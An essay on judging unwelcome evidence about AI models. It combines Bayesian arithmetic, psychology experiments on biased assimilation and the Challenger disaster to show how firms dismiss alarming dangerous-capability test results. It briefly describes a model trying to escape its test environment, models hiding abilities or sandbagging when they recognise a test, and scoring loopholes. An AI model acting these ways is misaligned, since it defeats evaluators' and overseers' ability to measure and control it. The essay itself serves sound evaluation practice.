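Disbelieving a finding is a fault only if the evidence was strong enough to justify belief, and arithmetic can show how strong it has to be. Suppose testers have reason to think a new model has a 5% chance of having some dangerous ability. This is the prior, the probability before seeing the evidence. Their test flags 80% of models that have the ability and wrongly flags 20% of those that don't. A model with the ability is therefore four times as likely to be flagged as one without it, a figure called the likelihood ratio.

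Of a thousand such models, 50 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 40 of them. It would also flag 190 of the 950 safe models. So 230 models would be flagged, and only 40 of those, or 17%, would be dangerous. This 17% is the posterior, the probability after seeing the evidence. A manager would therefore be right to say, after one positive result, that the model is probably safe.

A second, independent test with the same error rates would flag 32 of the 40 dangerous models and 38 of the 190 safe ones, so a model flagged twice has a 46% probability of being dangerous (32 out of 70). After a third positive result, the probability is 77%.

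| Prior | After one positive | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 14% | 39% |
| 5% | 17% | 46% | 77% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% |

The error is to return to 5% after each result. A manager who does this hears about the first test, moves from 5% to 17%, correctly judges that the model is probably safe, and files the report. When the second report arrives, he starts again from 5%, reaches 17% again, and files that one too. After three tests he is still at 17%, when he should be at 77%. The error is hard to spot from outside because each test is weak evidence on its own, so each decision looks reasonable.

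The manager's one good reply is that the results may not be independent. If all three tests used the same practice network, with the same overlooked vulnerability, the second and third add very little to the first. But this is a claim about the tests that someone can check, and the objection fails if each team used a different network.

The table also shows how two reasonable people can disagree. After two positive results, someone who started at 1% still thinks danger is unlikely, while someone who started at 20% is fairly sure of it. Both have raised their odds by the same factor, whereas someone showing the Semmelweis reflex would hardly change theirs.

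Where the prior came from matters a great deal, though. With a strong enough prior, a person can reasonably reject evidence without knowing what is wrong with it. If a test indicates that a spam filter can design a virus, it is sensible to conclude that the test is broken. Claims about a new frontier model rarely deserve that much confidence. If the 5% comes from the record of earlier models, it describes weaker systems than the one under test, and the reason for testing is that the new model may be different. OpenAI had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face.

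None of this determines what the company should do. Even if everyone agrees that the model is probably safe, a 17% chance of serious harm may be ample reason to delay a release, depending on how bad it would be to release a harmful model or delay a safe one.

### Counting the same doubt twice

A new AI test usually has unknown error rates, unlike the test discussed so far, so a surprising result is evidence about the test as well as the model.

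Suppose the test is equally likely to work as before or to be pure noise, flagging half of all models regardless of what they can do. The prior for danger is still 5%, and the test flags the model. A working test would flag only 23% of models like this one, since most of them are safe, whereas a noise test would flag 50%. Trust in the test should therefore fall from 50% to about 32%, while the probability that the model is dangerous should rise from 5% to about 9%. It is reasonable to trust the test somewhat less after an alarming result, though people who do so are often accused of making excuses.

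The manager's mistake is to reinterpret the same result using his lowered trust in the test. He reasons that a flag from such an unreliable test can't mean much, recalculates the danger from 5% using his new trust of 32%, and gets 7%. But his earlier figure of 9% already accounted for the possibility that the test was noise, so he has counted the same surprise against the test twice. If he keeps lowering his trust because of the same flag, he will end up back at 5% and convinced that the test is worthless, when that single result should have made him somewhat more worried.

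The economists Hsiaw and Cheng call this kind of mistake pre-screening in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*. A person who pre-screens first uses an expert's report to judge the expert's credibility, then uses that judgement to decide how much to believe the same report. They argue that pre-screening explains why people who disagree about the facts in areas such as medicine and climate change so often also disagree about which experts to trust.

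Even a suspect test should raise someone's estimate of the danger if it keeps giving the same result. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the test is pure noise, and that a noise test would have a 50% chance of flagging the model on each run. If the test keeps flagging the model on fresh runs, their probability of danger should rise from 9% after the first flag to 14% after the second, 20% after the third and 28% after the fourth, which is more than five times what it was before the first flag.

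A better way to handle doubt about a test is to run it on models already known to be harmless. A working test should flag about two in ten, and one that produces only noise should flag about five. If it flags two, trust in the test rises to 76% and the probability of danger rises to 14%. If it flags five, the probability of danger falls to less than 6%. Honest doubters should welcome this check because it could prove them right. A manager who doubts a test but has no interest in checking it seems much more likely to be showing the reflex.

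### Looking hard only at bad news

Noise is a general worry about a test. Critics often find something more specific, such as a flaw in the task or a mistake in the scoring. A critic may have found the problem only because he was hoping to, but that motive doesn't discredit his objection.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), argues that having a justified belief does not entitle someone to ignore evidence against it. He starts with a dogmatist, who reasons that since his belief is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, so he can ignore it. This argument is hard to answer because someone who is justified in believing that a model is safe does seem justified in believing that evidence to the contrary is misleading. Kelly accepts a solution from another philosopher, Gilbert Harman. Once someone has the contrary evidence, his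 original belief may no longer be justified, and then he is no longer justified in ignoring the evidence.

Kelly also argues that what it is reasonable to believe should depend on the evidence a person has, not on the order in which it came. Suppose a dogmatist consults two equally reliable authorities who contradict each other. He believes the first and dismisses the second, so his opinion depends on which one he happened to consult first.

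Kelly then contrasts two ways of rejecting an argument. Socrates argues that people have immortal souls, and his companion Cebes is sure that they do not. In one version, Cebes replies that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake somewhere. In the other, the same conviction makes him go through the argument with unusual care, and he finds a real equivocation that he would have missed if he had been neutral. Kelly considers the first response generally illegitimate and the second perfectly proper, because Cebes now rejects the argument for a flaw that would be just as much of a flaw if someone else had found it.

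An engineer who badly wants a launch to go ahead may dig through an alarming test and discover that the model's training data contained the answers. Her objection is sound whatever her motive, because the test is contaminated. Similarly, the money an AI company has at stake is a good reason to check its objections, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, as critics often assume it does.

Correct dismissals can still mislead a company if it checks alarming results more carefully than reassuring ones. Suppose a company runs ten independent tests on a model, each with the 80% and 20% error rates from before, and starts with a 50% probability that the model is dangerous. Five tests come out alarming and five reassuring, and two in each group are flawed. If the company examines all ten and discards the four flawed ones, three alarming results remain against three reassuring ones, and the probability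 of danger stays at 50%. If it examines only the alarming ones, three alarming results remain against five reassuring ones, and the probability falls to 6%. Every rejection was correct, so an auditor who checked them one at a time would find no errors.

Kelly thinks uneven scrutiny can be reasonable. Scientists spend far more effort examining results that conflict with their theories than results that fit, and few people would want them to stop. He argues that practical concerns, such as having a plane to catch, may help determine how long to examine a piece of evidence, but not how confident to be. A release date might therefore be a good reason to stop checking a test, but it is not a reason to believe that the model is safe.

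He does say, however, that people who know about the tendency to examine unwelcome evidence more closely should be less confident in their original beliefs, because their evidence probably favors those beliefs. People who have never heard of the tendency can be reasonable without correcting for it. Companies that employ professional testers can hardly use that excuse.

Kelly disagrees on one point with Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, the psychologists who ran the best-known experiment on how people judge evidence against their beliefs. They thought it reasonable to give more credence to studies that agree with a belief, as long as the belief was already well founded. Kelly replies that this is a mild form of dogmatism, and that it again makes the outcome depend on the order in which the evidence arrives.

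Both sides seem to be partly right. Suppose the prior probability of danger is 50%, and two different tests each have an even chance of being noise. One indicates that the model is safe and the other that it is dangerous. The correct probability of danger is then still 50%, whichever result came first, and the probability that each test is informative falls from 50% to 45%. A conflict with earlier evidence can count against a new test, as Lord, Ross and Lepper thought, but it must count equally against the earlier evidence, which a confident manager is likely to forget.

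### When one result moves people in opposite directions

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that two people can see the same result and each become surer of what they already believed, without either being irrational. They describe two doctors who disagree about which of two diseases a patient has. A test shows high cholesterol, and both become more confident in their own diagnosis. This can be rational if high cholesterol points to one disease when blood sugar is low and to the other when it is high, and the doctors have different expectations about this patient's blood sugar.

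Jern and colleagues also prove when it cannot be rational for two people to move in opposite directions after seeing the same result. If they agree on how probable the result would be under each hypothesis, and disagree about nothing else that affects its meaning, their beliefs must move in the same direction. A further factor, like the blood sugar, makes opposite movements possible but uncommon. When Jern and colleagues simulated such situations with random probabilities, people with opposing beliefs moved further apart in roughly 5% to 12% of trials, depending on the set-up.

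In Jern and colleagues' worked example of bias among researchers, Alice thinks it 80% likely that the death penalty deters crime, and she also thinks that most experts disagree with her. She then reads one study that supports her view and one that opposes it. She suspects that the experts are wrong and that their opinion has biased their research, so the opposing study is only weak evidence against her view. On the probabilities in the example, her confidence should rise to about 88%. Bob, who has the opposite beliefs, should fall from 20% to 12%. Jern and colleagues claim only that experiments had not ruled out this kind of reasoning, not that people in those experiments used it.

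Another of their cases is closer to AI safety. In a 1991 experiment, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a real breakdown that had been safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became more certain that it was not. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have expected breakdowns and judged the technology by whether it contained them, while opponents saw any breakdown as a sign of danger.

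Suppose an AI company's monitoring catches a model trying to escape from its test environment and stops it. An executive concludes that the safeguards work, while a safety researcher concludes that the model tries to escape. Given only these facts, both are right, and neither is necessarily showing the reflex.

Still, we can test the executive's reasoning by asking whether, before the incident, she would have called a month without escape attempts a good sign. If so, she cannot also count the attempt as a good sign, because an observation supports a claim only if its absence would have lowered confidence in that claim. If her confidence rises whatever happens, something other than the incidents is raising it. We should test the researcher's reasoning the same way.

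### Why tests of AI models invite doubt

All of these calculations require a rough idea of how good a test is, which is often the hardest part with AI models. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, including contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It defines validity as how well a test measures what it claims to measure. According to the paper, high-quality standard tests are difficult to develop because benchmarks fail to capture the complexity of the real world. Different tests of a model's values can also give very different results because of simple features of their design.

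Some problems make a model look safer than it is. One is weak elicitation, where testers fail to draw out an ability the model has because they wrote poor instructions or gave it too few tools or too little time. This mostly undermines reassuring results. With the test described earlier, a clean result lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 5% to 1.3%. If weak elicitation causes the test to catch only 30% of dangerous models instead of 80%, with the same rate of false alarms, a clean result lowers that probability only to 4.4%. The company then learns almost nothing from a clean result, but the report looks just as reassuring.

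Contamination usually makes a score too high. If the tasks or their solutions were in the training data, the model may reproduce answers it could not have worked out. Broken tasks can make a score too low or too high. A task with a missing file is impossible to solve, so a capable model will look weak. A scoring program with a loophole will give credit for work the model never did.

A result is harder to interpret when the model recognises the test, because the error could go in either direction. The model may behave better than it would in real use, or hide an ability. But it may also treat an obviously staged scenario as fiction and act the villain, in which case the result exaggerates the danger. The testers can't tell which of these happened just from knowing that the model recognised the test. They would have to make the scenario more realistic, or vary what the model could recognise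 in some other way, and see whether the behaviour changed.

Finally, a result may be correct and still not carry over to real use. A practice network has no staff to notice odd traffic and disconnect the attacker. On the other hand, a real attacker can spend months on a target, while a test may end after a few hours. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, trace possible routes from AI to global catastrophe and warn that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole route. A model that finds a serious software flaw has taken one step towards a damaging attack. Someone still has to gain access, avoid detection and do the damage. If a tester announces that the model could bring down a power grid, a sceptic may fairly point this out, but should still believe that the model found the flaw.

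An honest objection therefore has to fit the result. Weak elicitation is no reason to doubt a high score, and contamination is usually no reason to doubt a low one. If an executive objects only that AI testing is an immature science, that is a reason to distrust the reassuring tests too. Throwing out an alarming test does not show that the model is safe. It returns the company to its prior, which was 5% in the example. If 5% was worrying enough to justify a test, the company still needs one.

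### Rejection is not a credential

Companies can use the weaknesses of tests as an excuse to dismiss findings, and their critics can misuse Semmelweis's story to defend them. Anyone whose finding a company has rejected can point out that many doctors in Vienna rejected Semmelweis's too. The comparison flatters the critic but doesn't show that the finding is right, because people reject bad findings as well as good ones, and usually reject more of the bad ones.

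Suppose half of all alarming findings are sound, and a company's rather poor reviewers reject 90% of the unsound ones but also half of the sound ones. A rejected finding then has a 36% chance of being sound, down from 50%, so even these reviewers' rejections are some evidence against a finding. Rejection would count in a finding's favour only if the reviewers rejected sound findings more often than unsound ones, and a critic who believes this about a company needs to show it from the company's record.

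Semmelweis is a misleading example here because people remember him for having been right about handwashing. Plenty of other doctors in the 1840s must have had wrong theories that their colleagues rejected, but those cases are largely forgotten.

The label can also make a critic's position impossible to refute, much as self-infection did for Semmelweis's theory. If a critic treats every objection from a company as another symptom of the reflex, the company cannot answer him even when it has found a real flaw in the test. Safety researchers can show the reflex too. A researcher who is certain that a model is dangerous and attributes every clean result to sandbagging, without looking for signs of it, is rejecting evidence because it conflicts with a settled belief.

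## How people judge evidence against their beliefs

Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments on how people treat evidence they would rather not accept. They often invent a study, write two versions with the same method section but opposite results, and ask people to judge how well the researchers carried it out. If readers consistently rate the method higher in one version, they must be reacting to the result.

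### Two studies of the death penalty

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known of these experiments. Forty-eight undergraduates, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it, read two invented studies on whether it deters murder. One study concluded that it does and the other that it doesn't.

Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, describe the procedure. The 48 students, drawn from a group of 151 at Stanford, all had strong, consistent opinions. Each first read a card with only the result of a study and said how far it had changed their mind. They then read about the study's method and what critics had said about it, rated the study from −8 to 8, and wrote a short essay explaining the rating. They said again how far their opinion had moved, then repeated these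 steps with the other study. One study compared neighbouring states and the other followed murder rates over time. The experimenters varied which design went with which conclusion, so a general preference for one design could not explain the ratings.

| How well the researchers had conducted the study | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Study finding that executions deter murder | 1.5 | −2.1 |
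| Study finding that they don't | −1.6 | −0.3 |

This is biased assimilation, judging evidence to be of higher quality when it agrees with what one already believes. People can show this bias without rating the agreeable evidence highly. The opponents rated even the study that supported their side slightly negatively, but they rated the opposing study much lower.

The students also reported that reading both studies had strengthened their original views, by 1.5 points among supporters and 1.7 among opponents. The experiment became famous because this result suggested that showing two opposed groups the same mixed evidence makes them disagree more.

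Later studies have supported the finding about ratings much better than the finding about polarisation. When Guess and Coppock gave the same materials to 118 people online in 2014, supporters rated the study they agreed with 3.2 points above the other, and opponents 2.8 points. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, also found substantial biased assimilation across four studies. People are poor judges of how far their own opinions have moved, and according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared opinions before and after the evidence, rather than asking people how much they had changed, has found polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that polarisation does happen, but infrequently.

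Guess and Coppock also note that the original experiment had no control group, since every student read one study from each side. In their larger version, they randomly varied how many studies people read for and against deterrence. Each study against it lowered belief in deterrence by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale among people with extreme opinions on the death penalty, and by 0.24 among the rest, after adjusting for differences between participants. So people can rate a study poorly and still move toward its conclusion. A harsh review of an alarming AI test is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer's opinion hasn't changed.

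### A mistake that reviewers missed

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested the same idea on professional reviewers instead of undergraduates. He sent a short invented paper to 75 people who had refereed for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted the use of rewards to change behaviour. The paper was about whether children who win prizes for solving puzzles lose interest in puzzles once the prizes stop. Some psychologists had argued that they do, but behaviourists had almost uniformly denied it.

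Mahoney sent reviewers different versions of a paper about rewarding children. In one version the rewarded children stayed interested, and in another they lost interest. He made the second version by swapping two sets of data and the labels on two curves in a graph. Of the 67 reviewers who replied, those who saw the welcome result rated the method 4.2 out of 6 on average and typically recommended acceptance after moderate revision. Those who saw the unwelcome result rated it 2.4 and typically recommended major revision or rejection.

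Mahoney's best evidence came from a mistake he had overlooked in the paper he sent to reviewers. The paper described dividing eight children equally into three groups, which is impossible, and then reported results for twelve children. Three of the 12 reviewers who saw a result that supported their views caught the mistake, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw a result that contradicted their views. The mistake was real, so the bias was entirely in how closely reviewers looked.

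Another 14 reviewers saw the introduction and method but no results, and five of them caught the mistake. That rate was much closer to the rate among reviewers who liked the result than among those who disliked it, which suggests that unwelcome results made reviewers more careful than usual, rather than welcome results making them careless. But the groups were small, and the reviewers without results had only one sign of the mistake to notice rather than two. Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' beliefs from their work for the journal rather than asking them.

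The reviewers expected their ratings of the method to agree at about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the actual figure was 0.03. With that much disagreement, nobody could have identified a biased review by reading it. Mahoney could detect the bias only because he had assigned the versions of the manuscript at random. Outsiders who study one AI company's response to one test have no such comparison.

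A larger experiment found the same pattern in the errors reviewers caught. Science News' *Journal bias* describes how a team led by the surgeon Seth Leopold planted five errors in an invented trial of antibiotics and sent it to reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. One version reported that one treatment did better, and the other reported no clear difference. The 210 reviewers who replied found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the other, and 97% recommended publishing the positive version, compared with 80% for the other. This shows a preference for positive results more than a defence of settled beliefs, since doctors were still debating which treatment was better. It also shows how much reviewers miss in general, since both groups overlooked more than four of the five errors on average.

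### Telepathy and a strip of paper

A blog post, *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), summarises a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Koehler on parapsychology, a subject on which scientists' beliefs were in little doubt. He wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 members of sceptics' organisations, asking them to evaluate versions of an invented telepathy experiment. The versions differed in the quality of the method, such as how well it kept the sender and receiver apart, and in whether the result was positive or negative.

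About a third of each group replied, and both groups rated the experiment more highly when they agreed with its result. The effect was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, though that difference could easily be chance. Some of their extra doubt may also be reasonable, because telepathy is so improbable. The written comments, most of them negative, are harder to defend, because the well-designed experiments did not receive significantly fewer negative comments than the badly designed ones. The sceptics criticised the good design less than the bad one, but the parapsychologists criticised both equally.

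People may also reject a result because they fear it, whatever they believed beforehand. In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. As Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* explains, each person put saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some were told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People for whom the unchanged strip was bad news waited longer before accepting the result, and more of them tested themselves again.

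Waiting and retesting are sensible precautions, but the people who got good news had just as much reason to doubt the strip. Of these experiments, this one most resembles the situation of a manager with a release date, who has something to lose from a bad result. However, most people expect to be healthy, so a bad result is surprising as well as frightening, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Other experiments on medical feedback found that surprise does matter, since people also doubted unexpected good results when those results were inconsistent.

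Neither surprise nor fear can fully explain bias. Ben-Shakhar, Bar-Hillel and colleagues (1998) gave expert clinicians psychological test results and suggested that the patient had one of two personality disorders. The clinicians tended to see the suggested disorder in the results, although they had no obvious reason to want either diagnosis. An executive who has heard for months that a model is safe could therefore misread a test of it even with nothing at stake.

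### Why this is not quite a reflex

In these experiments, people rarely rejected unwelcome evidence outright, but they examined it more closely than welcome evidence and so found flaws that the same scrutiny would also have revealed in the welcome evidence. Lord and colleagues proposed this mechanism, and Edwards and Smith (1996) tested it by timing people as they read arguments. People spent longer on the arguments they disagreed with and thought of more objections to them.

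Kunda (1990) argues more generally that people who want to be accurate use the methods of reasoning that seem most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion use those that seem most likely to produce it. People in the second group still need a case that looks reasonable to them, so they can't believe whatever they like. A strong enough result can therefore change their minds, but only if they weigh it.

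A second experiment by two of the original researchers supports this explanation. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) asked some readers of the death-penalty studies to consider how they would have judged each study if it had found the opposite result. This reduced the bias more than telling people to be fair. If people had been rejecting the evidence without thinking, a suggestion about how to think should have made little difference.

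The order of events in the original experiment is also hard to explain as a reflex. After reading only the result of a study that found no deterrence, supporters of the death penalty moved 0.7 points against it. After reading the study's details and critics' objections, they reported a shift of 0.7 points in favour of the death penalty. They apparently accepted the result at first and rejected it once they had something to criticise. This evidence is not very strong, because in Guess and Coppock's replication the unwelcome result on its own hardly moved anyone.

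If an AI company answers an alarming test result with twenty pages of detailed, correct objections, its staff have weighed the result, which rules out the Semmelweis reflex, but they may not have been impartial. MacCoun (1998), reviewing research on bias in how people interpret studies, cites the sociologist Robert Merton's norms of science, which include organised scepticism and disinterestedness. A person who attacks only unwelcome results follows the first norm but breaks the second, and may still feel like a good scientist.

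These experiments probably understate how often people ignore evidence altogether, because participants had to give some thought to the study they were asked to judge, while a manager can leave a report unopened. Similarly, most of the scientists who were sent Koehler's questionnaire never returned it, though nobody knows why.

### Corrections that were supposed to backfire

If people were as closed to evidence as the Semmelweis story suggests, correcting them would have no effect or would even strengthen their false beliefs. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler seemed to find that corrections can strengthen false beliefs, which psychologists call the backfire effect. In their study, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had them, as *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016) recounts.

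Wood and Porter tested for the backfire effect in experiments with more than 10,000 people, on 52 issues where they thought it likely to appear, and found no consistent sign of it. On the whole, people moved towards the facts even when the facts reflected badly on their own side. Swire-Thompson (2022) likewise notes several failed replications, though researchers still debate the effect.

This result gives testers little reason to fear that a clear warning will make managers more confident that a model is safe. But Wood and Porter told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that they were not rejecting decades of research on motivated reasoning. People in their experiments were especially ready to accept corrections that contradicted their opponents. Most of those corrections also stated a checkable public fact. An AI test with unknown error rates is more like the death-penalty studies,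 which had plenty to criticise.

### Whether expertise helps

Training in statistics might help people find better excuses for rejecting evidence instead of helping them judge it fairly. The best-known support for this idea came from Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues. They showed about 1,100 Americans a table of results from an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the people who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The users did worse overall, since 75% of them improved compared with 84% of the others, but the cream seems to work if one looks only at the largest number.

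People who were good with numbers solved this problem more often than people who weren't. Kahan's team then presented the same kind of table as crime figures from cities that had or hadn't banned concealed handguns. This time, participants did better when the correct answer suited their politics, and the gap between left and right was widest among those who were best with numbers. They apparently accepted the tempting wrong answer when they liked it and did the division when they didn't.

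This finding, known as motivated numeracy, closely fits the idea of unequal scrutiny, but it has not held up well. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative sample of Americans. The evidence therefore doesn't justify assuming that an AI company's statisticians are more biased than its press officers.

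In *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, Doebel and Hassani (2023) found that prior beliefs influenced psychological scientists' judgements of invented results even more than undergraduates'. However, only the scientists, who were graduate students and faculty, recognised when an experiment's results were weak. The study was presented as a conference poster, so it deserves less weight than the larger experiments.

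Experts' beliefs may also affect the results they produce. In *158 scientists used the same data, but their politics predicted the results*, Dolan (2026) reports that researchers who independently analysed the same dataset tended to reach conclusions that matched their ideology. Ideology wasn't randomly assigned, so other differences between the researchers may explain part of the pattern. Analysing complex data and designing a dangerous-capability evaluation both involve many defensible choices, so a tester's expectations could influence the score before any manager sees it.

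The most encouraging evidence comes from psychologists who saw other teams fail to repeat well-known findings. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021), a University of Alabama dissertation, followed 1,096 participants who estimated the size of effects before and after large replication projects. They changed their minds about as much as they had predicted, though less than they should have if they trusted the replications. They showed no sign of criticising a replication more when doing so would have protected their earlier opinion. One likely reason is that many laboratories had run the same test, which left reluctant readers much less to object to than a single study would.

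A recent experiment studied a group closer to the people who build AI. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, authors at a machine-learning conference rated the quality of reviews of their own papers. They rated reviews that recommended acceptance about 1.4 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than those that recommended rejection. Part of that gap could reflect real differences in quality, but a bias remained when the researchers compared matched pairs of reviews. The authors gained nothing from the ratings, which could not affect whether the conference accepted their papers.

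### One evaluation with two results

None of these experiments involved AI company staff judging a safety test, so applying the results to them is inference. The following example is invented, and the checks in it are guesses based on what students, reviewers and patients did.

A company gives two models the same dangerous-capability evaluation of 100 hacking tasks, with a warning level of 35 tasks solved. The first model solves 40, which is alarming, and the second solves 30, which is reassuring. The staff believe both models are safe.

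| Possible check | After the alarming 40 | After the reassuring 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the training data contain the solutions? | Very likely | Unlikely |
| Did the scoring program credit work the model never did? | Very likely | Unlikely |
| Did the practice network have an accidental weakness? | Very likely | Unlikely |
| Does a second run give the same score? | Likely | Unlikely |
| Did missing files or broken tools cause some failures? | Unlikely | Possible, if someone thinks of it |
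| Would more time or better instructions raise the score? | Unlikely | Possible, if company policy requires it |

The first three checks can only lower a score, and the last two can only raise it. Starting with the checks that could overturn the current result is reasonable. But if the staff make every effort to lower a high score and little effort to raise a low one, nearly all their corrections will lower scores.

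Suppose each model solved ten tasks only because of a loophole in the scoring program, and failed another ten that it would have solved if its tools had worked. These errors cancel out, so the correct scores are still 40 and 30. The staff go through the first model's successes, find the ten false ones and lower its score to 30. They don't examine its failures or the second model. Although every correction they made was right, the company's records now show two models that scored 30, when the first should be above the warning level.

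Reruns can have the same effect. The test described earlier flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. Suppose the company reruns it only when the result is alarming, and then uses only the second result. A dangerous model now passes 36% of the time instead of 20%, though the share of safe models that raise a false alarm also falls, from 20% to 4%. If the company forgets the first result, it will underestimate the risk. An alarming run and a reassuring run of this test cancel out exactly, so a model that started with a 5% probability of being dangerous is back at 5% after both. Someone who sees only the second run will put the probability at 1.3%.

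A real company could also be biased in the other direction. Safety testers often expect models to be dangerous, so they may check a low score for signs that the model is hiding an ability but accept a high score without a similar check. OpenAI's rule of treating every measurement as a lower bound encourages testers to look for hidden ability. If testers push scores up and managers push them down, the errors might partly cancel, but only if both groups have time to check the results and both sets of corrections reach the final report.

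## How organisations miss their own warnings

In the experiments on biased judgement, each person had the evidence in front of them. In a large organisation, one person may find a problem, another interpret it and a third decide what to do. A warning can then have no effect even if none of them is unusually biased. Some of the best evidence comes from NASA's loss of two space shuttles, because investigators could question the people involved and read their files.

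### How damage became normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint, with the second as a backup. Morton Thiokol built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes a test in 1977, nine years before the accident, in which engineers filled a booster case with water under pressure and found that the joint opened when it should have closed. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this would cause significant problems and scheduled no further tests. Marshall's engineers were more worried. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote memos in 1978 and 1979 objecting to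 the design, and his branch chief signed them. The first warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned about a twentieth of an inch into an O-ring. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected gas to touch the rings. Yet NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system, and nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight. A year later, Marshall accepted that the backup ring could stop working as the pressure rose. The shuttle kept flying, and as more rings came back burned, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

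Organisations can gradually come to accept a warning sign as ordinary because nothing bad followed it before. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996). When a shuttle booster's O-ring came back burned, engineers looked for the cause and tried to fix it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. Engineers could then compare the next burned ring with earlier burned rings and forget that the original design allowed for no burning.

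A safe flight is only weak evidence that a flaw is tolerable. If every launch had carried a 4% chance of disaster, NASA would still have had a 38% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger's last one without losing a shuttle.

PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book for people who work on patient safety, describes a culture in which people minimised, explained away or dismissed unwelcome test results. That sounds much like the Semmelweis reflex, except that NASA's engineers relaxed their original belief instead of clinging to it, moving from "no ring should burn" to "some burning is acceptable" as the evidence got worse.

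### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected a temperature of 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight, in January 1985, had been at 53°F (12°C), and a lot of soot had got past the first ring. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings were at least that warm. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later told the Rogers Commission that sealing the joint with a cold ring was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

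A fair critic could find weaknesses in their case. Soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly could not put numbers on his concern when asked. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, said the group also had two tests in which a ring sealed in time at 30°F, though not in a real joint.

The engineers had better evidence than they presented. The Rogers Commission later plotted the flights by temperature, including those with no damage. All four flights with joints colder than 65°F had O-ring damage, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of damage on all four of the coldest flights would be less than 1 in 200. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line was chosen after looking at the data, but such a chart would have answered the objection about the warm flight.

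George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. A senior vice president then asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When Thiokol rejoined the call, it recommended launching.

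Late that night, Mulloy and his manager, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. They discussed rough seas where ships were due to recover the boosters, but apparently not the O-rings. Aldrich, the launch director and NASA's head of space flight had final authority, and all three testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. They had also not known that the boosters had been under a formal launch constraint since July 1985 because of O-ring damage, or that Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row.

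Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that division into teams and levels keeps information from the people who would need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. Marshall did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it was not in the anomaly reports sent to Aldrich's office. Mulloy thought the cold was an issue for his own level to handle, and that Thiokol had settled it. According to the Rogers Commission, nobody thought to invite a safety specialist to the teleconference.

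But structure explains only part of the failure. A colleague had advised Reinartz to alert Aldrich, and Reinartz testified that he himself decided not to. The commission also criticised managers at Marshall for trying to resolve serious problems internally instead of reporting them.

### Whether the managers knew they were gambling

Some evidence supports a rival explanation, that managers under schedule pressure understood the danger and launched anyway. Mulloy admitted that he may have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had to reassess its data because its recommendation was not acceptable. Mulloy denied directing the reassessment. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer".

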